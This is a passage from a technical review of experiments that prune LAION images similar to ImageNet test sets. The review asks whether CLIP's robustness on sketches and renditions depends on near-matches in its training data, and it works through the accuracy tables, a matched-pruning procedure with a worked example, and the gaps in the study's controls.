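They did not establish why. One plausible reason is that ImageNet's training images vary less than LAION's in their relevance to the test sets. Every ImageNet image shows one of the 1,000 classes, so even the least similar images help the model learn classes that are tested, and few of the most similar images are sketches. LAION has many sketches among its most similar images, and its least similar images may have nothing to do with any ImageNet class. But the two experiments also used different network designs and training methods, so CLIP's way of learning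 could itself be more sensitive to similar images.

### A core set of 100 million images

Because far-pruning did so little harm, Mayilvahanan and colleagues used it to build a small training set that lets CLIP perform well on all six test sets. They removed the LAION-200M images that were far from every test set and kept 100 million, about a quarter of the size of LAION-400M. They released the result, which they called a core set. The table compares it with other training sets by the zero-shot accuracy, in percent, of a ViT-B/32 trained on each.

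| Training set | Images | Average | Sketch | R | Val | V2 | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | 400M | 51.09 | 49.39 | 73.48 | 62.94 | 55.14 | 21.64 | 43.94 |
| LAION-200M | 200M | 50.67 | 48.61 | 72.63 | 62.12 | 54.16 | 21.68 | 44.80 |
| Core set (LAION-200M far-pruned by all six test sets) | 100M | 50.71 | 49.23 | 72.30 | 62.80 | 54.72 | 21.60 | 43.64 |
| LAION-400M far-pruned by all six test sets | 100M | 48.67 | 48.11 | 70.14 | 61.90 | 53.11 | 19.43 | 39.30 |
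| LAION-200M far-pruned by ImageNet-Sketch | 100M | 50.44 | 50.21 | 72.67 | 62.27 | 53.77 | 20.77 | 42.95 |
| LAION-200M far-pruned by ImageNet-Val | 100M | 50.07 | 47.53 | 70.40 | 62.79 | 54.35 | 21.65 | 43.70 |
| LAION reduced by SemDeDup alone | 100M | 43.70 | 41.70 | 67.05 | 52.19 | 44.96 | 16.71 | 39.59 |

The core set averaged 50.71%, within half a point of LAION-200M and LAION-400M. A dataset of the same size made with SemDeDup, the deduplication method behind LAION-200M, averaged only 43.7%. Deduplicating LAION-400M to half its size had barely changed the average, but halving it again lowered the average by seven points. By that stage most of the true copies are gone, so SemDeDup has to remove different images that happen to be similar, regardless of what they show. Far-pruning instead keeps the images most relevant to these six tests.

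Deduplicating first also helped. Far-pruning LAION-400M directly to 100 million images gave an average of 48.67%, two points below the core set, probably because some of those images were duplicates.

CLIP trained on the dataset far-pruned by ImageNet-Val scored 47.53% on ImageNet-Sketch, only about one point less than with all of LAION-200M. This is unexpectedly high because the researchers chose the dataset's images for their closeness to ordinary photographs. Either many drawings are among the 100 million images nearest to those photographs, or CLIP can score well on sketches without many of LAION's drawings. The accuracy figures don't show which explanation is right.

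Mayilvahanan and colleagues made the core set to help other researchers study which properties of the data matter, not as an alternative to general pruning methods, which mostly do not use the test sets. Because they chose the training images by looking at the test images, good scores on those six test sets cannot show that the data would serve for other purposes. The digit results suggest that it might not, since far-pruning lowered accuracy on MNIST and SVHN in several cases.

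Mayilvahanan and colleagues described the core set more carefully over time. In the first version of their paper, from October 2023, they wrote that it could be considered to contain "all data points that impact OOD performance". In the later version, they removed that sentence and added the tests on digits. They kept the remark that dissimilar images act more like noise in the training data, which fairly describes the effect of those images on the six ImageNet test sets but not on digits.

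*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a similar trade-off in language models at a larger scale. It introduces BETR, a method that ranks web documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. BETR embeds the questions and a sample of 10 million documents, ranks the documents by similarity to each question, and scores each document by its best rank. A fast classifier trained on these scores then predicts which documents in the full collection would score well. In a study of more than 500 models, training on documents that BETR selected for ten standard benchmarks took less than half the computation to reach the same average score as training on a strong existing dataset. Targeting those benchmarks improved scores on them but weakened broader capabilities. Models trained on documents selected for 39 other benchmarks did not score highest on the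 original ten but remained competitive.

BETR used only the benchmarks' training questions, and its developers removed text that overlapped with the test questions. The core set, by contrast, was selected and later evaluated using the same images.

The BETR experiments also suggest that the best amount of pruning depends on the size of the model. At a training budget of 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, models did best when trained on the top 3% of the data, but the researchers estimated that 30% would be best at 10²³ operations. If CLIP behaves similarly, a larger CLIP model might benefit from some of the 100 million images that a ViT-B/32 could do without.

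Abbas, Rusak and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Pruning of Web-Scale Datasets Based on Complexity of Concept Clusters*, pruned LAION without consulting the test images. They sorted the images into clusters by content, kept more images from clusters that were varied and far from other clusters, and discarded the most typical images in each cluster first. A ViT-B/32 trained on the result beat the standard LAION-400M model by more than one percentage point on ImageNet, with about 28% of the data and computation. Its score is not directly comparable with the core set's, because they started from a different LAION collection that earlier filters had already cleaned. But the result shows that a model trained on a dataset of roughly this size can do well on ImageNet even if nobody selects the data for resemblance to ImageNet's test images.

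### Why bulk removal cannot settle the question

Near-pruning shows that similar data matter, but it removes far more than close matches. Suppose ImageNet-Sketch contains a pencil drawing of a beagle. Near-pruning first removes any copies of it, then other pencil drawings of beagles, and may go on to remove drawings of other dogs, cartoon dogs and eventually photographs of beagles. If the retrained model fails on the test drawing, it may have lacked similar drawings to learn from, or it may have seen too few beagles of any kind to recognize one. Only the first explanation supports the suspicion that CLIP's score depends on close matches in LAION.

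Even the mildest near-pruning removed a quarter of LAION-200M. In their next experiment, Mayilvahanan and colleagues needed to remove only 8.3 million images to make LAION no closer to ImageNet-Sketch than ImageNet's training set is. Near-pruning removed at least six times as many, so most of the drop in accuracy could come from removing images that matched the test images no more closely than ImageNet's training images did.

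The drop in accuracy on all six test sets also indicates that near-pruning removed whole subject areas. Removing the images nearest to ImageNet-Val lowered accuracy even on ImageNet-Sketch, though those images probably don't closely match most sketches. The two test sets share their classes, so removing many images related to those classes would lower accuracy on both.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* provides a comparable case. Its method, BETR, selects documents by their similarity to benchmark questions. Benchmark scores rose even though the highest-ranked documents had a cosine similarity of only about 0.5 to the questions, which the researchers took as a sign that web text and the questions overlap little. This suggests that selecting data by similarity can work largely by supplying more material on the right subjects. The 0.5 figure comes from a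 text encoder and has no direct equivalent among CLIP's image similarities.

In the October 2023 version of their paper, Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded from near-pruning that "a large chunk of CLIP's performance directly stems from similar images". In the later version, they say only that performance is directly related to similarity, and they add that images removed in such large numbers are "not yet very specific to the test set". To compare CLIP fairly with ImageNet-trained models, they had to remove only the images that made LAION closer to the test set than ImageNet was.

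## Pruning LAION down to ImageNet's level of similarity

Bulk removal had no natural stopping point, so for their main experiment Mayilvahanan and colleagues took one from ImageNet. They deleted a LAION image only if it was more similar to some test image than any image in ImageNet-Train was, and called these "highly similar images". Models trained on ImageNet do badly on sketches. If CLIP still does well on them after training on the pruned LAION, which has no closer matches to the test images than ImageNet has, then closer matches cannot explain its better performance.

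### The matching rule

ImageNet-Train is closer to some test images than to others. It may contain a near-copy of one sketch and nothing much like another. One cut-off for the whole test set would therefore remove too much around the first sketch and too little around the second, so the researchers gave each test image its own threshold. Their procedure for one test set, which this report calls matched pruning, has four steps:

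1. For each test image, find the most similar image in ImageNet-Train. The similarity of the two is the test image's threshold.
2. Compare every LAION-200M image with every test image.
3. Remove a LAION image if its similarity to any test image exceeds that test image's threshold.
4. Add ImageNet-Train to the LAION images that remain.

To state this formally, let s(t, x) again be the perceptual similarity of two images, and write s_i(D) for the nearest-neighbour similarity of test image t_i to a training set D (s_test in the earlier notation). The similarity gap between D and a test set T is the full list of these values:

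G(D, T) = { s_i(D) : i = 1, …, |T| }

Despite its name, the similarity gap is a list of numbers, not a difference or an average. For ImageNet-Sketch, the list has 50,889 numbers, one per sketch, and a higher number means that the training set is closer to that sketch. The October 2023 version of the paper used distances instead of similarities and called the list the generalization gap.

Now let I be ImageNet-Train and L be LAION-200M. The highly similar images are

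H = { x in L : s(t_i, x) > s_i(I) for at least one i }

and the new training set D′ consists of I and everything in L that is not in H. Its similarity gap equals ImageNet's, G(D′, T) = G(I, T), for two reasons. No remaining LAION image exceeds any threshold, and for every test image ImageNet-Train contains an image that reaches the threshold exactly.

Geometrically, each test image is the center of a ball that reaches to the nearest ImageNet training image, and the rule deletes every LAION image inside any of these balls. The match to ImageNet's level of similarity is exact only as measured by the CLIP encoder, so the pruning can miss similar images that the encoder doesn't recognize as similar.

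Comparing all six test sets with LAION-200M takes about 33 trillion similarity calculations, too many results to store easily. The team's public code, described in Ecosyste.ms' software catalogue entry *clip-ood*, therefore works through LAION in chunks. It keeps only the k most similar LAION images for each test image, merges the lists from all the chunks, and then applies the thresholds. This gives the same result as the full rule as long as no test image has more than k LAION images above its threshold. If one does, some of those LAION images could stay in the training data.

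In an earlier project, *Data-Centric Debugging*, Singla, Chegini and colleagues (2022) used a coarser version of this idea. They added Flickr photographs to the training set to correct the mistakes of ImageNet-trained models. To keep the test fair, they required the new images to be at least as different from the test images as ImageNet's training images are. But they compared images only within a class and set one threshold for the whole class, so a new image could be closer to an unusual test image than any ImageNet training image is. Setting a threshold for each test image prevents this.

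### A worked example

In an invented example, the test set has two images, t₁ and t₂, and LAION has four. The highest similarity of any ImageNet image is 0.62 to t₁ and 0.80 to t₂, so these are the thresholds.

| LAION image | Similarity to t₁ (threshold 0.62) | Similarity to t₂ (threshold 0.80) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.91 | 0.55 | Goes, because 0.91 > 0.62 |
| b | 0.60 | 0.78 | Stays |
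| c | 0.65 | 0.79 | Goes, because 0.65 > 0.62 |
| d | 0.40 | 0.85 | Goes, because 0.85 > 0.80 |

Pruning keeps only image b. It removes c because c's similarity to t₁ is 0.65, which is higher than any ImageNet training image's similarity to t₁. Image c is even more similar to t₂, but that similarity is just within the limit for t₂.

This is also why no cut-off in the near-pruning ranking gives the same result as matched pruning. That ranking depends only on an image's highest similarity to any test image, which is 0.79 for c. A fifth image with similarities of 0.50 and 0.79 would rank the same as c, but matched pruning would remove c and keep the other image.

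Before pruning, LAION's similarity gap is 0.91 for t₁ and 0.85 for t₂. With only b left, the gaps are 0.60 and 0.78, slightly below ImageNet's. Adding ImageNet-Train raises them to 0.62 and 0.80, exactly matching ImageNet's.

### Adding ImageNet-Train

CLIP needs captions, but ImageNet has only class labels, so Mayilvahanan and colleagues gave every ImageNet image the caption "a photo of a {object class}".

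After LAION is pruned and ImageNet-Train is added, the closest training image to every test image comes from ImageNet-Train. For ImageNet-Val, the addition changes more than the pruning does. About 85% of the validation images were already closer to an ImageNet-Train image than to any LAION image, so pruning LAION has no effect on them, but adding ImageNet-Train brings the training data closer to them.

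The addition also gives CLIP more than a million cleanly labelled examples of the classes in the tests. A fair baseline must include those examples too, so the researchers compared the pruned datasets with LAION-200M plus all of ImageNet-Train. They report the baseline's size as 200,966,589 images, but the two parts add up to 201,105,441. The difference, 138,852, is exactly the number of images they removed for ImageNet-A, so the published size probably comes from a subtraction error.

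They also repeated the experiment without ImageNet-Train in any of the datasets. In that version, the pruned LAION data is no closer to any test image than ImageNet is, but it may be farther away, as in the example before the last step.

### How many images the rule removed

The researchers applied the rule to each test set separately, and then to all six together by removing every LAION image whose similarity to any test image exceeded that test image's threshold. The resulting datasets include sketch-pruned, which matches ImageNet's similarity to ImageNet-Sketch, and combined-pruned, which does so for all six test sets. The last two columns of the table follow from the removal counts and the share of test images whose nearest neighbour is in LAION-200M.

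| Test set | LAION images removed | Share of LAION-200M | Test images with a closer match in LAION-200M than in ImageNet-Train | Removals per such test image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 4.2% | 49,591 | 168 |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 2.9% | 26,022 | 220 |
| ImageNet-Val | 377,340 | 0.19% | 7,440 | 51 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 274,325 | 0.14% | 3,548 | 77 |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 0.13% | 11,445 | 23 |
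| ImageNet-A | 138,852 | 0.07% | 3,415 | 41 |
| All six combined | 12,352,759 | 6.2% | 101,461 | 122 |

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Val have almost the same number of test images, but the rule removed 22 times as many LAION images for ImageNet-Sketch. This is partly because a test image causes removals only if LAION has a closer match for it than ImageNet does. That is true of nearly seven times as many images in ImageNet-Sketch as in ImageNet-Val.

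Each of those sketches also accounts for over three times as many removals, because the thresholds for sketches are low compared with their similarity to LAION images. A test sketch's similarity to its nearest neighbour is most often about 0.65 in ImageNet-Train and about 0.8 in LAION-400M. In the examples that Mayilvahanan and colleagues show, the ImageNet neighbour of a sketch is usually a photograph of the same kind of object. A LAION drawing of that object easily exceeds a threshold set by a photograph, and LAION often has many such drawings.

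A closer match in LAION does not always lead to many removals. LAION has a closer match than ImageNet-Train for 62% of ObjectNet's images, but the rule removed only 23 LAION images for each of them. This fits the earlier finding that LAION and ImageNet-Train are about equally similar to ObjectNet overall. LAION's closest image is often more similar than ImageNet-Train's, but probably only slightly, so few other LAION images lie above the threshold. The total for ImageNet-A is small partly because the test set has only 7,500 images.

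The averages in the last column understate how many LAION images exceed a typical threshold, because an image that exceeds the thresholds of ten sketches counts only once.

The six separate counts add up to 15.1 million, 2.8 million more than the combined count, so some LAION images were highly similar to images in more than one test set. Most of this overlap must be between ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, because the other four sets together account for only about a million removals. The counts imply that between 1.7 and 2.8 million LAION images were pruned for both, including at least 30% of those pruned for ImageNet-R.

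*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024), a follow-up by an overlapping team, lists combined-pruned with 187,471,515 images. This is exactly the number left in LAION-200M after removing the 12,352,759 highly similar images, and it excludes ImageNet-Train.

Even the combined version of the rule removed only a quarter as many images as the mildest near-pruning, which *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* uses as its control for similar images. In that study, accuracy fell substantially after the pruning, but CLIP still did better on concepts that appear more often in training. Removing too many images was safe there because the aim was to test whether this pattern would persist, not to measure how much accuracy depends on highly similar images.

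### The fairly close images that remain

Matched pruning equalises the similarity of each test image to its nearest neighbour, but not the number of training images that are almost as close. Suppose the nearest ImageNet image to a violin sketch has a similarity of 0.65, and only two others exceed 0.60. The pruned LAION could still contain 200 images between 0.60 and 0.65, and the two training sets would have the same similarity gap.

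Mayilvahanan and colleagues counted such images using what they call normalised similarity. For a training image x, let t* be the test image most similar to it. Then

normalised similarity of x = s(t*, x) / (threshold of t*)

In the worked example, image b is most similar to t₂, so its normalised similarity is 0.78 / 0.80, or 0.975. The researchers counted the training images with a value above 0.9, which lie just inside the threshold. Each training image counts once, under its closest test image.

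| Test set | Pruned LAION-200M | ImageNet-Train | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,859,133 | 131,087 | 67.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 7,376,362 | 121,160 | 60.9 |
| ObjectNet | 1,558,301 | 52,277 | 29.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 1,118,150 | 138,975 | 8.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1,919,398 | 326,517 | 5.9 |
| ImageNet-Val | 2,344,086 | 531,982 | 4.4 |

For ImageNet-Sketch, the pruned LAION data has 8.86 million images just inside the thresholds, slightly more than the 8.34 million that the rule removed for being outside them. That is about 174 per test sketch, compared with 2.6 in ImageNet-Train. LAION has more of these images because it is larger. They make up under 5% of the pruned LAION data, compared with 10% of ImageNet-Train.

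The paper's text understates the imbalance. The researchers write that the pruned LAION datasets have 5 to 20 times as many images near the thresholds as ImageNet-Train, but their counts give ratios from about 4 to 68. Only the ratios for ImageNet-A and ImageNet-V2 fall within the stated range. The ratio is above 60 for ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, the test sets on which CLIP has its largest leads.

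They seem to make another slip when they define normalised similarity, describing the denominator as the test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-200M before pruning. With that denominator, no LAION-200M image could score above 1, because none is more similar to the test image than its nearest neighbour. Yet the researchers write that they pruned the images scoring above 1, which makes sense only if the denominator comes from ImageNet-Train, as in the formula above.

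Even with that correction, an image can score below 1 and still be removed. Image c in the worked example scores 0.79 / 0.80, or 0.99, because t₂ is its closest test image, but the rule removes it because of t₁. Dividing the similarity to each test image by that test image's threshold and taking the largest result would avoid this. The published counts may therefore omit some surviving images that lie just inside the threshold of a test image other than their closest one.

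Matched pruning directly tests whether CLIP succeeds because LAION contains closer matches to the test images than ImageNet does. The imbalance matters if CLIP benefits from LAION having far more fairly close images, because the pruned data still has that advantage. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the large and varied set of images near the thresholds to strongly influence CLIP's performance, and they leave the effects of density and diversity to later work.

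A stricter rule could reduce the imbalance. In the first version of the paper, the researchers noted that their method extends to the k nearest neighbours, and that they used only one for simplicity. To match the ten nearest, for example, one could lower each test image's threshold to its similarity to the tenth-closest ImageNet image, and remove every LAION image above that. ImageNet-Train would then supply all ten of the closest training images. This would delete more of LAION, and a large enough k would remove whole subject areas, as near-pruning does.

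### What the thresholds leave out of account

The rule, like the similarity measure it uses, ignores captions, so the number of removed images only roughly indicates how much useful training material CLIP lost. The researchers did not extend the experiment to retrieval tests, in which a model must match images with full captions, because that comparison would also have to account for the captions.

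Pruning to ImageNet's level of similarity can still leave near-copies of some test images in LAION. A few test sketches and renditions have near-copies in ImageNet-Train, so the threshold for them is above 0.95.

Drawings and paintings that are not copies are more common. In their 2024 follow-up, Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained classifiers to separate photographs from renditions and applied them to ImageNet-Train. The classifiers labeled 0.40% of the images as renditions at a strict setting, which counts only the clearest cases, and 1.18% at the default setting, or about 5,000 to 15,000 images. If one of these renditions is the closest ImageNet image to a test sketch, it probably sets a higher similarity threshold than a photograph would, and pruning keeps LAION drawings up to that threshold. Pruning also keeps LAION drawings that don't closely resemble any test image, whatever their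 style.

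## Accuracy after retraining on the pruned data

Mayilvahanan and colleagues trained a new ViT-B/32 CLIP model from scratch on each matched-pruned dataset and tested it zero-shot on all six test sets. As in the bulk-removal runs, each model made 32 passes through its data in batches of 33,600 image-caption pairs, on eight A100 graphics processors. The other settings came from OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP. The sketch-pruned model trained for about 184,000 steps, slightly fewer than the 192,000 for the model trained on the unpruned data.

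### Results on the six test sets

The table gives each model's accuracy in percent. All of these training sets include ImageNet-Train.

| Training set | Sketch | R | Val | V2 | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned baseline | 50.21 | 72.90 | 68.66 | 59.70 | 23.33 | 43.99 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch (sketch-pruned) | 44.78 | 69.35 | 68.34 | 59.52 | 22.70 | 44.12 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 46.92 | 69.48 | 68.71 | 59.60 | 23.44 | 45.08 |
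| Pruned for ImageNet-Val | 49.58 | 72.74 | 68.62 | 59.47 | 23.47 | 45.08 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-V2 | 50.45 | 72.58 | 68.79 | 59.84 | 23.19 | 45.33 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-A | 50.25 | 72.44 | 68.85 | 60.05 | 22.99 | 44.43 |
| Pruned for ObjectNet | 50.14 | 72.82 | 68.75 | 59.37 | 22.70 | 43.73 |
| Pruned for all six (combined-pruned) | 44.12 | 67.88 | 68.05 | 58.61 | 22.15 | 44.39 |

Accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch fell from 50.21% to 44.78% after pruning for ImageNet-Sketch, and to 44.12% after pruning for all six test sets. Accuracy on ImageNet-R fell from 72.90% to 69.48% after pruning for ImageNet-R, and to 67.88% after pruning for all six. On the other four test sets, even pruning for all six changed accuracy by no more than 1.2 percentage points.

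Pruning for one of the two stylised test sets also lowered accuracy on the other. Pruning for ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.6 points, slightly more than pruning for ImageNet-R itself did. Yet at least two thirds of the images removed for ImageNet-Sketch were no closer to any ImageNet-R image than ImageNet's training images are. Some drawings therefore seem to help CLIP classify renditions that they don't closely match.

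Mayilvahanan and colleagues then repeated the experiment without ImageNet-Train in any of the training sets:

| Training set | Sketch | R | Val | V2 | A | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-200M | 48.61 | 72.63 | 62.12 | 54.16 | 21.68 | 44.80 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-Sketch | 43.22 | 69.60 | 61.55 | 53.53 | 22.28 | 42.77 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-R | 45.66 | 68.28 | 61.73 | 54.10 | 21.67 | 42.90 |
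| Pruned for ImageNet-Val | 48.38 | 72.20 | 62.12 | 54.76 | 21.45 | 42.79 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-V2 | 48.62 | 72.30 | 62.48 | 53.83 | 22.13 | 43.38 |
| Pruned for ImageNet-A | 48.49 | 72.15 | 62.49 | 54.38 | 21.63 | 43.25 |
| Pruned for ObjectNet | 49.03 | 72.90 | 62.30 | 54.21 | 22.64 | 42.80 |
| Pruned for all six | 41.97 | 67.25 | 61.50 | 53.65 | 21.72 | 42.23 |

Sketch-pruning again lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by 5.4 points. The combined pruning lowered accuracy somewhat more than before, by 6.6 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 5.4 on ImageNet-R. In this series, pruning for ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R by 4.4 points, compared with 3.0 for sketch-pruning, so being close to the particular test images did make some difference.

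Comparing the two baselines also shows that adding the labelled ImageNet-Train photographs raised accuracy by 6.5 points on ImageNet-Val and 5.5 on ImageNet-V2, but by only 1.6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 0.3 on ImageNet-R. Little of CLIP's remaining accuracy on sketches and renditions therefore comes from adding these photographs.

### The size of the drop

Mayilvahanan and colleagues write in their introduction that the pruning "only marginally decreases performance". This understates the drop on ImageNet-Sketch, where CLIP lost 11% of its original accuracy. They are more accurate in their discussion, where they say that highly similar images are clearly a factor, but not the most important one.

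CLIP classified about 25,550 of the 50,889 test sketches correctly before sketch-pruning and about 22,790 afterwards, a drop of 5.4 percentage points. By the earlier estimate, near-copies of test sketches added only about 0.6 points to CLIP's accuracy, so most of the drop must come from removing images that resemble the test sketches without copying them.

The drop in accuracy suggests that close matches cause much of the earlier correlation between similarity and accuracy. In that correlation, accuracy on sketches rose by about 5.5 points for every 0.1 of similarity. Pruning lowered the typical similarity of the closest match from about 0.8 to about 0.65, so accuracy should have fallen by about 8 points if closeness caused the whole correlation, but it fell by 5.4. This calculation is rough and assumes a linear relation. The rest of the correlation could reflect how easy the drawings are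 to recognise.

OpenAI's ViT-B/32, trained on its private collection of 400 million pairs, scores 42.32% on ImageNet-Sketch and 69.24% on ImageNet-R. The sketch-pruned models beat it on both test sets, with or without ImageNet-Train. Switching from OpenAI's collection to LAION-400M raises accuracy on sketches by 7 points, so the choice of web dataset matters at least as much as the highly similar images.

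### Noise and missing controls

Two CLIP models trained on the same data usually differ slightly in accuracy, because training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order. Researchers usually measure this noise by repeating each run with different random seeds. Mayilvahanan and colleagues report a single result for each dataset, probably because each run took several days.

The ObjectNet scores give a rough idea of the noise. In the runs with ImageNet-Train, they range from 43.73% to 45.33%, with no obvious relation to what the pruning removed. For example, pruning for ImageNet-V2 deleted 0.14% of LAION-200M, and accuracy on ObjectNet rose by 1.3 points. In the runs without ImageNet-Train, all seven pruned models scored between 1.4 and 2.6 points below the baseline, including the model pruned for ImageNet-A, whose training set lost only 138,852 of almost 200 million images.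 Removing so few images is unlikely to have lowered accuracy by 1.6 points, and the baseline run more likely happened to score high. Differences of one or two points on ObjectNet therefore mean little.

The paper's text does not reflect this scatter. Mayilvahanan and colleagues write that the combined-pruned model scores below the baseline on all six test sets, but it scores 0.4 points above the baseline on ObjectNet. They also write that pruning for ImageNet-Val, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A or ObjectNet changed no score by more than 1% of its value, but pruning for ImageNet-V2 raised the ObjectNet score by 3%.

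Scores on ImageNet-Sketch are steadier, perhaps partly because it has almost three times as many images. The baseline and the four models whose pruning removed hardly any drawings scored between 49.58% and 50.45% with ImageNet-Train, and between 48.38% and 49.03% without it. The 5.4-point drop appeared in both series and is six times the wider of these two ranges. The drops on ImageNet-R, 3.4 and 4.4 points, are also well outside the scatter on that test set, so the effects on both test sets are almost certainly real.

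The design also lacks a control model trained on LAION-200M minus a random 8.3 million images, so some of the drop could come from having less data. Halving LAION-400M lowered accuracy on ImageNet-Sketch by only 0.8 points, but this is a lenient comparison because the halving removed near-duplicates that contributed little to CLIP's training. In a harsher comparison, the model trained on the dataset that SemDeDup reduced to 100 million images scored 6.9 points below the LAION-200M model on ImageNet-Sketch. Even if every halving lowered accuracy that much, losing 4.2% of the images would lower it by only about 0.4 points.

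The results across test sets also suggest that having less training data does not explain the drop on ImageNet-Sketch. When the researchers halved LAION-400M, accuracy fell by 0.8 points on both ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-Val. Sketch-pruning without ImageNet-Train lowered accuracy by 5.4 points on ImageNet-Sketch but only 0.6 on ImageNet-Val.

Most highly similar images probably show an object from one of ImageNet's classes, so pruning removes examples of those objects as well as close matches to the test sketches. A random control would not separate these two effects. A better control would delete an equal number of less similar images of the same objects. The small loss on ImageNet-Val suggests that CLIP can still recognize the classes in general, but it does not show how much accuracy CLIP would lose on sketches if the deleted images were, say, ordinary photographs of violins and dogs.

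### Test sets with little to prune

Pruning for ImageNet-Val, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A or ObjectNet hardly changed accuracy on the corresponding test set. With ImageNet-Train included, the changes were −0.04, +0.14, −0.34 and −0.26 points, respectively. These are weak tests of the hypothesis because each pruning removed less than 0.2% of LAION-200M. The results would look much the same if similar images mattered greatly for CLIP's accuracy on these test sets but LAION had few images closer to them than ImageNet's.

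The ObjectNet result is slightly more informative, because pruning removed closer matches for 62% of the test images without measurably changing accuracy. But judging by the removal counts, many of those matches were probably only a little closer than ImageNet's.

CLIP's lead on ObjectNet also counts against the hypothesis. After pruning for ObjectNet, CLIP scores 43.73% on it, seven points more than the ImageNet-trained ResNet-101, although CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-Val is more than eight points lower. Even before pruning, LAION was not clearly closer to ObjectNet than ImageNet was, so highly similar images were already a poor explanation for this lead.

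### Comparison with ImageNet-trained models

The paper's central argument is a comparison of the sketch-pruned CLIP model with an ImageNet-trained model that has the same accuracy on ImageNet-Val, 68.34%. Such a model should score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, according to the line that Fang and colleagues plotted for ImageNet-trained models. The pruned CLIP model scores 44.78%, about 30 points more, although its training data are no closer to the test sketches than ImageNet's are. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that high similarity to the test set is not the main reason for CLIP's performance, and that CLIP learns more general features from the scale and diversity of its data.

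The same comparison shows how much of CLIP's advantage the pruning removed. The unpruned baseline has nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet-Val, so the line again predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch:

advantage before pruning ≈ 50.2 − 14 ≈ 36 points

advantage after pruning ≈ 44.8 − 14 ≈ 31 points

Pruning reduced CLIP's lead on sketches by 5.4 of about 36 points, or 15%. If CLIP led mainly because LAION had closer matches to the test sketches than ImageNet did, removing those matches should have eliminated most of the lead.

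The 15% drop in CLIP's accuracy on sketches measures the effect of removing only the highly similar images. It may understate how much these images contributed, because several images can provide the same information, and the millions of fairly similar images still in the data may have compensated for many of the deleted ones. A model trained on the highly similar images without the fairly similar ones might also do well on sketches.

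The 14% figure looks too low. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) tests public models on the same benchmarks, and its ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 gets 69.8% on ImageNet-Val and 20.2% on ImageNet-Sketch.

None of the ImageNet-only models tested there scores as low as 14% on sketches. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* (2020) reports nearly the same score for ResNet-18, 20.23%. A line through ResNet-18 and ResNet-101 on the logit scale predicts about 19% on sketches for an ImageNet-trained model with CLIP's ordinary accuracy. The line is based on only two models, but ResNet-18 is so close to CLIP in ordinary accuracy that the slope hardly affects the estimate. Relative to 19%, CLIP's advantage was about 31 points before pruning and 26 after, so pruning removed about a sixth of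 it.

Network design does not explain the remaining gap. A ViT-B/32 trained only on ImageNet with SAM, a method that favours solutions less sensitive to small changes in the weights, reaches 73.7% on ImageNet-Val and 23.0% on ImageNet-Sketch. The sketch-pruned CLIP model has an image encoder of the same basic design and lower accuracy on ImageNet-Val, yet it scores almost 22 points higher on ImageNet-Sketch.

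The training method can matter more. *Robust and Generalizable Visual Representation Learning via Random Convolutions* introduces RandConv, which passes training images through a randomly weighted filter that scrambles fine texture but keeps larger shapes. A ResNet-18 trained this way scores 30.70% on ImageNet-Sketch, 10.5 points more than the standard version, without additional training images. The usual training method is therefore part of why ImageNet-trained models do badly on sketches. Taori and colleagues had found that data augmentation rarely helps on natural shifts, but the seven shifts they studied did not include ImageNet-Sketch or ImageNet-R.

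Pruning reduces CLIP's lead over the RandConv model from 19.5 points to 14. By this measure, the highly similar images account for only 28% of CLIP's lead, even over this much stronger model. The comparison does not hold ordinary accuracy equal, however.

On ImageNet-R, pruning removed a smaller share of CLIP's lead over ResNet-18. ResNet-18 scores 33.1%, almost 40 points less than CLIP trained on the unpruned data. Pruning for ImageNet-R reduced that lead by 3.4 points, and pruning for all six test sets reduced it by 5.0 points, or 13%.

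### Ordinary accuracy on two kinds of images

All these comparisons use ImageNet to measure every model's ordinary accuracy. Shi and colleagues found that this overstates the robustness of models trained on other data, because their ImageNet accuracy tends to be low, which lowers the score that the line predicts for them.

For their second ordinary test set, they took a random sample of 15 million LAION pairs and labelled an image only if its caption matched exactly one ImageNet class. They set aside 50 images for each of 408 classes, 20,400 in total, and trained their own LAION models on the rest. The predicted accuracy on a shifted test set is then

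β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

where x is the accuracy on ImageNet, y is the accuracy on the LAION images, and expit turns a logit back into an accuracy. Shi and colleagues chose w₁, w₂ and b to fit 107 models: 37 trained on ImageNet, 14 on LAION and 56 on mixtures of the two.

As an invented example, let w₁ = 0.4, w₂ = 0.8 and b = −0.8. An ImageNet classifier that gets 70% on ImageNet and 30% on LAION images has a predicted sketch accuracy of 24%. A CLIP model that gets 63% on ImageNet and 65% on LAION images has a predicted sketch accuracy of 48%. If both models score as predicted, CLIP's effective robustness is zero, even though it beats the classifier by 24 points on sketches.

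In the actual data, ImageNet accuracy alone explained 28% of the variation in ImageNet-Sketch accuracy on the logit scale, and the two accuracies together explained 94%. For ImageNet-R, the share rose from 22% to 98%. Shi and colleagues also applied the formula to public models that they had not used to fit it. These models were trained on LAION-400M and have the same ViT-B/32 design as those in the pruning experiments. The table gives their effective robustness in percentage points, on the classes that all the test sets share.

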